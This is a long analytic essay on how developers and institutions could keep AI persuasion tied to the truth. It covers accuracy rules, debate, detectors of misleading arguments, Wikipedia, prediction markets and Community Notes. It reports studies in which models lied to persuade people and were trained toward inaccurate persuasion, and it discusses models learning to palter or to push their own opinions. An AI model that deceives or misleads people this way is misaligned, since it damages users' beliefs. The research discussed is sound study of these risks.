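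A developer could require the model to give equal numbers of facts from each side. But with 8 of each, the listener stays at 50%, which is false balance. A representative selection, such as 6 for and 4 against, would take her to 80%. To enforce a representative selection, someone has to know roughly what the full set of facts looks like. On the minimum wage, economists would disagree about which studies belong in that set and how much each one counts.

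That dispute is at least narrower than one about the verdict. A union researcher can name a study the model left out, and a restaurant owner can check that it exists.

In some disputes, however, the conclusion is itself one of the statements a fact-checker would assess. In April 2020, a fact-checker relying on the WHO would have marked "COVID-19 is airborne" false. A model limited to statements rated accurate could have criticised the WHO's reasoning but could not have stated the correct conclusion.

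### Do listeners favour the truth anyway?

The rule would matter less if people could spot false arguments for themselves. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. To separate the truth of an answer from the model's reputation, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right.

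The models won people over in 81% of these conversations when they argued for the true answer and 71% when they argued for the false one. But this advantage depended on how sure people were beforehand. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. It was larger for confident people because they were much harder to mislead when they were right, but only slightly harder to correct when they were wrong.

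This fits the first two conspiracy experiments. Complete uncertainty is 0% confidence for Jones and colleagues but 50 on Costello and colleagues' conspiracy scale, so a belief of 25 or 75 on that scale is roughly equivalent to 50% confidence in an answer. Every participant in the conspiracy experiments fell within the range where Jones and colleagues would expect little or no advantage for the truth.

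Confidence is not a dependable safeguard, though. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult chatbots about things they don't know.

Conversation seems to help people who know something about the question. In one of the experiments, some participants saw only a message stating the supposed answer, and it moved them towards false answers as readily as true ones. Conversation moved participants more towards true answers than false ones, perhaps because they could ask questions and notice contradictions.

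Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped GPT-5. Humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. People did worst with false answers that they had thought were false. AI may have less trouble arguing for something it would normally deny. If so, human discomfort with lying gives truth an advantage that is smaller when AI does the persuading.

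### Honest arguments and persuasive ones

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general advantage for truth in four experiments with 4,607 people. Human writers based their messages on information they believed to be true, on information they believed to be false, or on whatever they liked (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the messages under the same conditions. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive, and the false ones often lowered their belief in the claim.

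These experiments varied the honesty of the argument, while the conspiracy experiments mostly compared opposite conclusions. The result suggests that an honest persuader may lose little persuasive power by refusing to lie, but not that true conclusions are always more persuasive. The messages were also short and one-way, so a reader who spotted a clumsy lie did not then get a fluent reply.

People may also overestimate how much honesty helps them persuade. *Why Don't People Lie More?* reports three experiments in which senders often overestimated how much more believable true messages were than false ones. A developer that relies on intuition could make the same mistake, and would do better to measure how persuasive its model is when it argues for true claims and for false ones.

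A different problem is that training for persuasion can make a chatbot less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a listener's political opinion most. A chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

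The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making more claims. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones added no further persuasion. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is only modest evidence because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 points.

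In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes these results as good news because the models changed minds with evidence and argument instead of psychological tricks. But listeners seem to respond to the amount of evidence even when they cannot check its quality. In the most persuasive set-ups, the chatbots made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

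However, persuasion training does not always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the models' accuracy rose by 4.9 points and their persuasiveness hardly changed. A developer that rewards persuasion should therefore also measure accuracy and penalise inaccurate claims.

Lying added little to persuasion in the political experiments, but preventing it greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories. The most likely explanation is that most political positions have plenty of facts to support them, so their advocates do not need to lie, while many conspiracy theories have few. If so, an accuracy rule would help the truth a great deal on vaccines and autism but very little on the minimum wage. Supporters of the settled-facts rule want much the same pattern, and an accuracy rule would produce it without anyone drawing up a list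 of settled claims.

### Can a habit learned on physics carry over to economics?

A more ambitious approach is to train the model on questions with known answers and hope it learns to argue honestly on all others too. In Forethought's *Project ideas*, Finnveden is optimistic about finding methods that work where the truth is known and then applying them where it is not. He suggests keeping some questions out of training to test whether a method works on unfamiliar ones.

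A developer might have the model argue for an assigned answer to a physics question and reward it for moving listeners towards the truth. When the answer was wrong, the developer would penalise the model for every listener it persuaded. Nobody would need to label the minimum wage claim as true or false. But the model could earn a high score by learning either of two habits.

The model might learn to avoid arguments that mislead people, which is what the developer wants, or it might learn to argue well for whatever it believes and badly for everything else. Either habit would favour the truth in physics, where a capable model is usually right. But with the second habit, the model's own opinion would determine which side of the minimum wage debate counts as true.

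The results from Jones and colleagues cannot rule out the second habit, even in models without this training. The models would normally have given the true answer anyway, so they may simply have been better at defending their own views. The results for human persuaders are more hopeful, because those arguing for the truth succeeded about as often if they had first got the question wrong (57%) as if they had got it right (55%).

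A developer could run the same comparison on a model, using questions it gets wrong when asked neutrally. If training still made the model more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, it would have learned something about good arguments. If the model became more persuasive when arguing for its own wrong answers, the developer would know that the training had strengthened its opinions.

Training a model on physics could also fail to teach it to avoid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. When models in the Jones experiments argued for a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. Across all the conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. A model could therefore become very honest about physics just by learning not to state falsehoods. Paltering is the bigger danger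 in debates about the minimum wage, where both sides can cite real studies.

The developer should therefore include checkable questions on which facts can easily mislead, such as old scientific disputes. A model could argue about what causes ulcers, using the evidence available in 1985. The case for stomach acid would include the fact that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, and the developer could penalise the model for using that fact to persuade listeners that bacteria played no part.

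Success in one subject is weak evidence of success in another. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who worked on helping models tell good arguments from misleading ones where the truth is known, and found that how easily models could be persuaded varied by subject. A developer should hold back whole subjects for testing, not just some questions from each. For example, it could train on physics and medicine and test on economic forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

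### Arguments that work only for true claims

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes studying the arguments themselves to separate asymmetric techniques, which favour the truth, from symmetric ones, which work about equally well for either side. Flattery is probably symmetric. In the Jones experiments, it was the strategy most strongly associated with a model's success, though models may also flatter people who have started to agree.

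In Davidson's plan, one AI tries to persuade people of claims that the researchers know to be true or false. A second AI, the detector, looks for features that are more common in arguments for the false claims, and warns listeners when it sees them. The persuader then has to find techniques that the detector doesn't recognise, and the detector learns those too. Davidson expects persuaders eventually to use asymmetric techniques whenever they are telling the truth, because the detector will count them as evidence of honesty. The techniques should be simple enough for people to check a random sample of the warnings.

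One of Davidson's examples is an argument that uses the word "important" in two senses. A person might miss the switch but could confirm it once a detector pointed it out. He also imagines a detector reporting that a technique is three times as likely to appear when an AI is lying. If the technique appears, a listener who began with even odds that the AI was honest should lower that chance to 25%.

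The Jones conversations show how hard it could be to find such features. The odds of using mathematics were about 2.6 times as high for models arguing for true answers as for models arguing for false ones. Models defending false answers more often acknowledged the listener's point of view, as in "I get why you'd think that". But acknowledging someone's view is not dishonest, and a persuader could easily stop doing it. Mathematics is also a poor guide on the minimum wage, since economists on both sides use it.

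The switch in the meaning of "important" is a better candidate because it is a flaw in the reasoning. A detector trained on such flaws could flag one in an argument about jobs without determining whether jobs would disappear. It would still miss the bias in a valid argument that relied on a one-sided choice of studies.

Davidson's research could also help people who want to manipulate others. One reader objected that criminals, advertisers and politicians could use any powerful techniques it uncovered, and compared the project to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Davidson would not release the AI trained to promote falsehoods, but a public list of what it had learned could still help manipulators. A developer could limit the risk by publishing common fallacies and restricting access to any techniques that are new and unusually effective.

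Finnveden suggests a political reason to start early. He thinks people may agree that a method is reliable while they don't yet know which side it will favour, but reject it once it contradicts them. For example, an employers' group and a trade union could agree on a list of misleading techniques before a detector examined either side's arguments about wages. Whichever side received more warnings would then find it harder to dismiss the list as biased, though it could still object to how the detector had applied it.

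### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. This directly addresses paltering, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out. If one AI cites only the 8 facts against a claim, its opponent can supply the 12 in favour. The developer does not need a representative list of facts, as long as the debaters know the facts and the judge can weigh them.

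Competition can also change whether persuasive skill favours the truth. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), models debated questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. But as Jones and colleagues note, the same study found that when a judge heard only one adviser, greater persuasiveness reduced the advantage of arguing for the truth.

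*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on controversial factual claims rather than the stories used in earlier work. Every type of judge was more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew those personas, and 77.3% when they did not.

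That is encouraging for debate as a way to inform people, but much less so as a source of truth labels. By the k/(1 + k) threshold, a labeller that is right 70% of the time does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong push is less than about 2.3 times the good from a right one. Scoring the judges also required a list of correct answers. No such list exists for the minimum wage, so nobody could calculate how often judges were right about it.

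The choice of judge matters too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people benefited from debate in a way that less capable models did not. A developer that used a cheaper, weaker AI to judge millions of debates could therefore lose the main benefit. A stronger AI might judge better, but it could also favour the answer it would have given without the debate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites evidence that larger models and those trained to reason are harder to persuade, which protects their correct answers but also makes their wrong ones harder to correct.

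Debate has limits even with a good judge. Two copies of one model will share many gaps in their knowledge, so both may miss the fact that would settle the question. Davidson worries that very persuasive debaters on both sides could deceive people, and that an AI could make an argument so complicated that nobody could find its flaw. A developer could reduce the shared gaps by using models from different companies, though their errors are correlated as well. It could reduce the risk from complicated arguments by letting judges reject any argument they cannot follow, but they would then reject some correct ones.

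A developer could also let each user decide. Someone who asked about the minimum wage would hear a committed advocate for each side, much as Mill wanted, and reach their own conclusion. No one would rule on the question for anyone else. But users would have to take the time to hear both sides, and some would choose the side they already preferred.

### What someone still has to decide

The approaches remove different rulings, so a developer could combine them. In each case, somebody keeps some power over what people come to believe.

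| Approach | What someone still has to decide | Likely effect on the minimum wage debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements only | Whether each factual statement is true | Both sides cite real studies but may choose them selectively |
| Representative evidence | Which facts are relevant and how strong they are | The two sides argue over which studies to include |
| Training on checkable questions | The answers used in training, and whether the habit has carried over | The model may argue honestly or push its own opinion |
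| Detecting misleading techniques | Which features of an argument deserve a warning | Listeners learn about bad reasoning but may miss selective evidence |
| Debate | Who judges, and which statements the debaters may make | Users hear the strongest case for each side |

Even if economists agreed on every employment figure, the accuracy rule could not determine which estimate of the minimum wage's effect a model should favour, or how a voter should weigh pay against jobs. The model could only present the rival estimates accurately and explain their assumptions.

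Ruling on facts instead of conclusions makes mistakes less damaging. In the example with 20 facts, a wrong label on the conclusion would make the model argue for the wrong side in every conversation. If a fact-checker wrongly banned 2 of the 12 supporting facts, a listener who heard the rest would still put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the truth.

That protection depends on the errors being few and scattered. If the fact-checker relied on one mistaken source and banned 5 of the supporting facts, 7 would remain against 8 opposing facts, and the listener would end up with odds of 2 to 1 against a true claim. This would happen even though the model had followed all of its developer's rules for honest argument and nobody had ruled on the conclusion.

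## Which institutions could keep truth labels open to challenge?

Wrongful bans like these could last for years unless someone outside the company can find them, object and get them lifted. Researchers have proposed several institutions that would give outsiders this power over truth labels, and a few existing ones already do something similar for encyclopedia articles and social media posts. They differ mainly in who may object, what it takes to change a label, who could capture the process, and how quickly mistakes are corrected.

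### A court for claims

Evans and colleagues propose a process much like a court's, in which the developer can present evidence and the evaluators publish their reasons and treat their rulings as provisional. The AI could also present evidence, and the evaluators would reopen old rulings without waiting for a complaint. Otherwise, a developer that lost a case might train its AI to avoid the claim, and the question would never come up again.

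If a penalised statement turned out to be true, the evaluators would cancel or reverse the penalty where they could. Evans and colleagues imagine a public health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. Evaluators who trusted the WHO might have penalised that statement. A promise to reverse the penalty later would make the agency slightly more willing to let its AI say it, but the reversal itself would come too late to warn anyone.

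Full hearings on millions of labels would be far too expensive. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest using cheap, public software to predict what a full investigation would conclude. Evaluators would investigate fully only when the prediction was very uncertain or someone paid for an investigation. With so few full investigations, they could afford expert panels, or juries of randomly chosen people with time to study the question. But if appeals cost money, a tobacco company could appeal every label about smoking, while a parents' group might not be able to afford even one. Refunding the cost of successful appeals would help.

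Outsiders also need to see which step of a ruling went wrong. Evans and colleagues propose deciding what a statement means separately from whether it is true. In an online discussion of their paper, a critic complained that PolitiFact had read literally Donald Trump's claim that there were no guns "whatsoever", but had read loosely a claim by Joe Biden about spreading the coronavirus. A defender of the proposal replied that "whatsoever" suggests a literal reading. The critic answered that Biden's claim was stronger, because he said something *could not* happen. They disagreed only about how to read the wording, and readers could not have seen that from a single published grade.

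### Rival certifiers and rival truths

A single court is an obvious target for capture. Evans and colleagues suspect that several bodies would be safer because no one group could easily control them all, but they concede that some group would be more likely to capture at least one. A critic responded that interest groups have already captured nearly every influential body to some degree, so the point of having several is that one might escape.

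Suppose each of five certifiers has an independent 30% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 83%, but the chance that all five are is only about 0.2%. If the critic is right and the risk is closer to 80% each, the chance that at least one stays honest is 67%, compared with 20% for a single certifier. Having several looks better in both cases, provided that people can recognise an honest one and want to use it.

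If people could choose among several evaluators of truth, they might prefer the one that agrees with them. A critic asked whether having several "Ministries of Truth" instead of one would simply split the internet into separate regimes of censorship and propaganda. One of the paper's authors replied that the standards could be voluntary, with users choosing among competing evaluators, and could vary by purpose. An AI that assesses the safety of nuclear weapons might need stricter standards than one that teaches children a language. The critic answered that free choice would be enough to divide people, because each major ideology would offer its own package and most people would accept the nearest one, along with some propaganda they disliked.

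That worry is especially serious for persuaders, because a user who picks a like-minded certifier would then hear skilled arguments for what they already believe. Testing every certifier on the same checkable questions and publishing the error rates would partly address this. It would expose a certifier that was wrong about vaccines, but not help much with questions about the minimum wage.

One critic had a sharper reply to the argument that capture is a matter of degree and that most questions have nothing to do with politics. If the evaluators are even somewhat biased, the critic argued, the AI may learn to serve an agenda instead of trying to tell the truth, and it might then slant answers that nobody had thought to check. This is speculative, but Fulay and colleagues found that labels on ordinary facts changed how models scored political statements.

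Another critic would ban or regulate any AI that a developer has optimised to persuade people, especially about politicised subjects. The advantage of a ban is that nobody has to judge what is true. But a ban would prevent an AI from persuading people that HIV causes AIDS, and regulators would struggle to define what it covers, since training a chatbot to please its users also rewards it for sounding convincing.

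Narrower rules may be more practical. In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests laws against paying developers to make their AI favour the payer, and against AIs that systematically tell different audiences contradictory things. An inspector could enforce both without truth labels. The second would apply to a company whose AI told restaurant owners that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs and told union members that it doesn't.

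### Wikipedia and prediction markets

Evans and colleagues also point to decentralised systems, which may be harder to capture because they rely on many scattered people. A critic replied that people widely accuse Wikipedia and universities of left-wing bias. The critic added that open-source software and prediction markets work well, but only on questions that real-world results settle fairly quickly. One of the paper's authors accepted that these were good points and that the paper may have sounded too optimistic, but still thought decentralised systems worth exploring, noting that some academic disciplines seem to track the truth fairly well on complex topics.

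On Wikipedia, almost anyone can object to a statement by editing the article or arguing on its discussion page. Editors must cite reliable published sources and may not add their own research. They must also give each significant view "due weight", or space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. An article on the minimum wage can therefore describe the rival findings without deciding between them. Editors settle disputes mainly by discussion, and objectors have the best chance of winning if they bring better sources.

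Whoever decides which sources Wikipedia treats as reliable has much of the power, and many complaints of bias are about those decisions. A small group can also take control of a smaller language edition. A report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found that a group of administrators and editors had controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and had promoted nationalist distortions of history. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but in 2005 a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations survived for more than four months. Mistakes in the sources themselves last longer. In April 2020 Wikipedia's rules favoured the WHO's mistaken position on the airborne spread of COVID-19, because most reliable sources repeated it.

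In a prediction market, a trader who thinks the price of an event is too low can challenge it by buying, and profits if the event happens. Prices can move within minutes of new evidence, and anyone who pushes a price in the wrong direction lets other traders profit by correcting it. Evans and colleagues imagine a subsidised prediction market that both AI systems and their evaluators treat as a trusted source. The evaluators would turn disputed statements into precise questions, and a sharp change in price could prompt them to reopen an old ruling.

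A prediction market, however, can settle bets only on outcomes that someone can observe. Traders can bet on next year's teenage employment in a state that raises its minimum wage, but no one can observe what employment would have been without the rise. A market could set one price for employment if the state raises the wage and another if it does not. But states may be more likely to raise wages when their economies are strong, so the difference between the two prices would not isolate the effect of the wage. Traders could also bet on what an expert panel will conclude, but the panel could be wrong.

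Even when a question is about an observable event, someone may have to judge the answer. In 2025 traders on the betting site Polymarket staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit by the end of June. Several news outlets described an outfit he wore that month as a suit, but holders of a cryptocurrency that Polymarket uses to settle disputes voted that it was not one.

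### Asking the public

Developers have also consulted ordinary people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the statements that had support across opinion groups into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's version. It performed as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, about disability, to Claude's constitution.

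OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and its 2025 public survey led to some changes in the Model Spec. In their experiments, both companies treated the public's input as advice and made the final decisions themselves.

Random selection makes a panel hard to fill with one side's supporters, though the people who write its questions and briefing papers can steer it. A panel also takes weeks or months. It would be a poor judge of whether a vaccine works, since its members would mostly rely on the experts who briefed them. It is much better suited to questions about values, such as how much worse it is to persuade people of a falsehood than to leave them unpersuaded of a truth. Experts have no special authority on that question, and the answer determines how accurate labels must be before persuasion does more good than harm.

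### How Community Notes decides

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, is the largest working example of a process that requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which they developed at Twitter. A contributor writes a note on a post, and others rate it as helpful or not. The algorithm sets aside notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters who have made fewer than 10. It then searches for the values that best predict all the remaining ratings from this formula:

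predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, μ, is how generous raters are overall, and i_u is how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n. The algorithm infers both from patterns in the ratings, without knowing anyone's party. If the rater and the note lean the same way, the product of f_u and f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating.

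The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint and generosity, and it alone determines the note's status. Everyone on the site sees the note if i_n is at least 0.40. A note with an i_n of −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and one in between waits for more ratings. The fitting process penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_u and f_n, so viewpoint accounts for as much of the ratings as possible before general helpfulness does.

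Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Of these people, 75 have a viewpoint of +1 and 25 have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, let μ + i_u be 0.2 for everyone and ignore the penalties.

| | Helpful ratings, larger side | Helpful ratings, smaller side | Total | Slant (f_n) | General helpfulness (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Not shown |
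| Second note | 54 of 75 | 18 of 25 | 72 | 0 | 0.52 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the smaller, which matches the ratings exactly. Three-quarters of the raters find the note helpful, but it stays hidden. A thousand more supporters from the larger side would leave its score at 0.30. The second note has fewer supporters, but 72% of each side finds it helpful, so X shows it.

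After a first run, the original system also dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and then ran again. This keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude someone who is right before everyone else. X has since added further rules. *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023) describes one that raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 when many raters reject a note for the same reason.

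### Accurate notes, but not many of them

In a survey experiment in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared this type of algorithm with Twitter's earlier rule, which accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. Notes chosen by the new algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a larger survey the following April, the reduction with the new algorithm was 26%. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

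*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, but the study was independent. The accuracy rate is very good for volunteers, though the study covers only one subject and does not count corrections that readers never saw.

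*Better with Experience* (2026) examined 48,295 notes on health and found that only 10.1% were ultimately rated "helpful". *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked about and Grok had rated for accuracy. X showed notes on 7.0% of the posts Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate. If Grok's verdicts were roughly right, inaccurate posts were more likely than accurate ones to get a note, but most of them didn't get one.

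Notes also arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) studied about 30,000 health notes and found that the median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and that raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of the notes never got a verdict.

AI has sped up the writing of notes on X. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and by September 2026 the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and a note usually needs about ten ratings, so the speed of the process depends on how quickly people rate.

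X's AI writer learns from what raters have found helpful. That is sensible if raters reward accuracy, but it also teaches the AI to avoid truths they dislike. The system withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings, so an accurate but unwelcome note could disappear before many people have considered it.

Organised groups try to influence the ratings too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note correcting one of its claims. The note had already earned "helpful" status but lost it after about a day, though this does not prove that the campaign worked. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. Outsiders can at least investigate such cases, because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings.

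### Why agreement across sides is not truth

Both sides can make the same mistake, as many people did about whether COVID-19 was airborne. A true note can also fail because one side dislikes it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) cites evidence that contributors are more likely to rate their opponents' notes as unhelpful. The formula measures whether a note appeals to people beyond one camp. Such appeal is evidence of accuracy when raters check the sources, but it can't replace that checking.

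A developer that borrowed the method for truth labels would also have to choose a default. Suppose a label stands until both sides support changing it. "Vaccines do not cause autism" would keep its "true" label even if one party turned against it, but a mistaken label would also stay if one party liked it. If a label instead lapses as soon as either side stops supporting it, mistakes are easier to remove, but either party can strip a settled claim of its label by rejecting it. A contested claim about the minimum wage probably wouldn't win support from both sides for either "true" or "false", so it would have no label under the second rule. Under the first, it would keep the label chosen by whoever labeled it originally.

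### Choosing the method before seeing the answer

Opponents may find it easier to agree on methods than on verdicts. In Forethought's 2024 essay, Finnveden proposes that organisations with different politics all inspect a single central AI project, or that they train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers converge. People who distrust one inspector could then rely on another. Forethought's earlier list of project ideas suggests that an outside group with enough technical ability could check a developer's claims by repeating its key experiments, or even a whole training run.

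The groups would probably train their AIs on much of the same text, so agreement between the AIs would be weaker evidence than if the groups had worked independently. Gab wanted a conservative chatbot and still got one that leaned left on many questions. If a union's AI and an employers' AI agreed about the minimum wage, the two sides would need to find out whether the agreement came from the employment data or from opinions in the training text. They could test this by having both AIs analyse new data with the economists' conclusions removed.

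Opponents could also follow Finnveden's advice to agree on a method behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows which side it will favour. At that point, most people expect a sound method to support them, because they think they are right. A union and an employers' group could agree in advance on which states to compare, which jobs to count and how large a fall in employment would matter. They could first try the method on old questions with known answers, and publish the agreement before anyone analysed the data.

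Nothing would force the losing side to accept the result, although a public commitment would make its objections less convincing. Groups can also predict which side an AI will favor more easily than they could in 2024, because newspapers now publish tests of how chatbots lean. A group that expects to lose can therefore refuse to sign. The idea should work best on questions that nobody has yet asked an AI to settle.

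### From sketches to working institutions

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools that could support any of these institutions. One would extend community notes to the whole web, with AI predicting which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful. Forethought estimates that writing a note for something as short as a tweet would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. A second would track how often public figures' claims and predictions proved correct. A third would test whether AI models favour their makers, for instance by swapping the company named in otherwise identical questions.

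A fourth, provenance tracing, would record where each claim came from and what it depends on. This would be especially useful for truth labels. If a fact-checker banned five true statements because of one mistaken source, a reviewer who discovered the mistake could find all five at once. Reviewers could also see which labels relied on the CDC's vaccine page before the agency rewrote it.

Forethought thinks that getting people to adopt and trust such tools may be harder than building them. Its 2026 essay recommends tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes over which ones deserve trust by inspecting the record. It also suggests a division of labour in which companies with huge computing budgets may build the most powerful tools, while smaller organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of them. The smaller organisations would still need access to the companies'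 systems, and funding that the companies did not control.

These institutions range from well-established ones to ones that do not exist yet, and much of the work is at an early stage. At Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, about 40 people built nine projects in eight hours. Forethought says early prototypes of reliability tracking exist.

| Institution | Who may object | What changes a label | Main risk of capture | Speed | Status |
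|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-like body | The developer, and perhaps anyone who pays | New evidence and a reasoned ruling | Politicians choose the judges | Probably months for a full case | Proposed |
| Competing certifiers | Users, by switching | Each certifier's own process | Customers reward flattering verdicts | Varies | Proposed for truthfulness |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Better sources and editors' agreement | A faction controls the editing or the list of trusted sources | Minutes to years | Working, but not as a court for AI labels |
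| Prediction market | Anyone with money to stake | Trading, then the outcome | Rich traders or biased referees | Minutes for prices, longer for outcomes | Working on questions with outcomes |
| Citizen panel | The people selected | Deliberation or a vote | Organisers choose the questions and briefings | Weeks or months | Tried by AI companies as advice |
| Community Notes | Contributors | Support from raters who usually disagree | Organised rating, or the platform's owner | Often most of a day | Working on social media posts |
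| Models trained by rival groups | Any group that can afford one | Comparison of the models' answers | Shared training data hides a shared bias | Unknown | Proposed |

A developer could combine several of these. It could let anyone challenge a label, use AI to gather evidence from both sides, and send the hardest cases to a jury that the company did not choose. While a serious challenge was pending, the AI could stop arguing for the claim and only describe the evidence. That would limit the damage from a wrong label, but campaigners could keep the AI from arguing for a claim about vaccines by filing one challenge after another. The jury would need the power to dismiss challenges that brought no new evidence. Someone would also have to appoint the people who run the jury.
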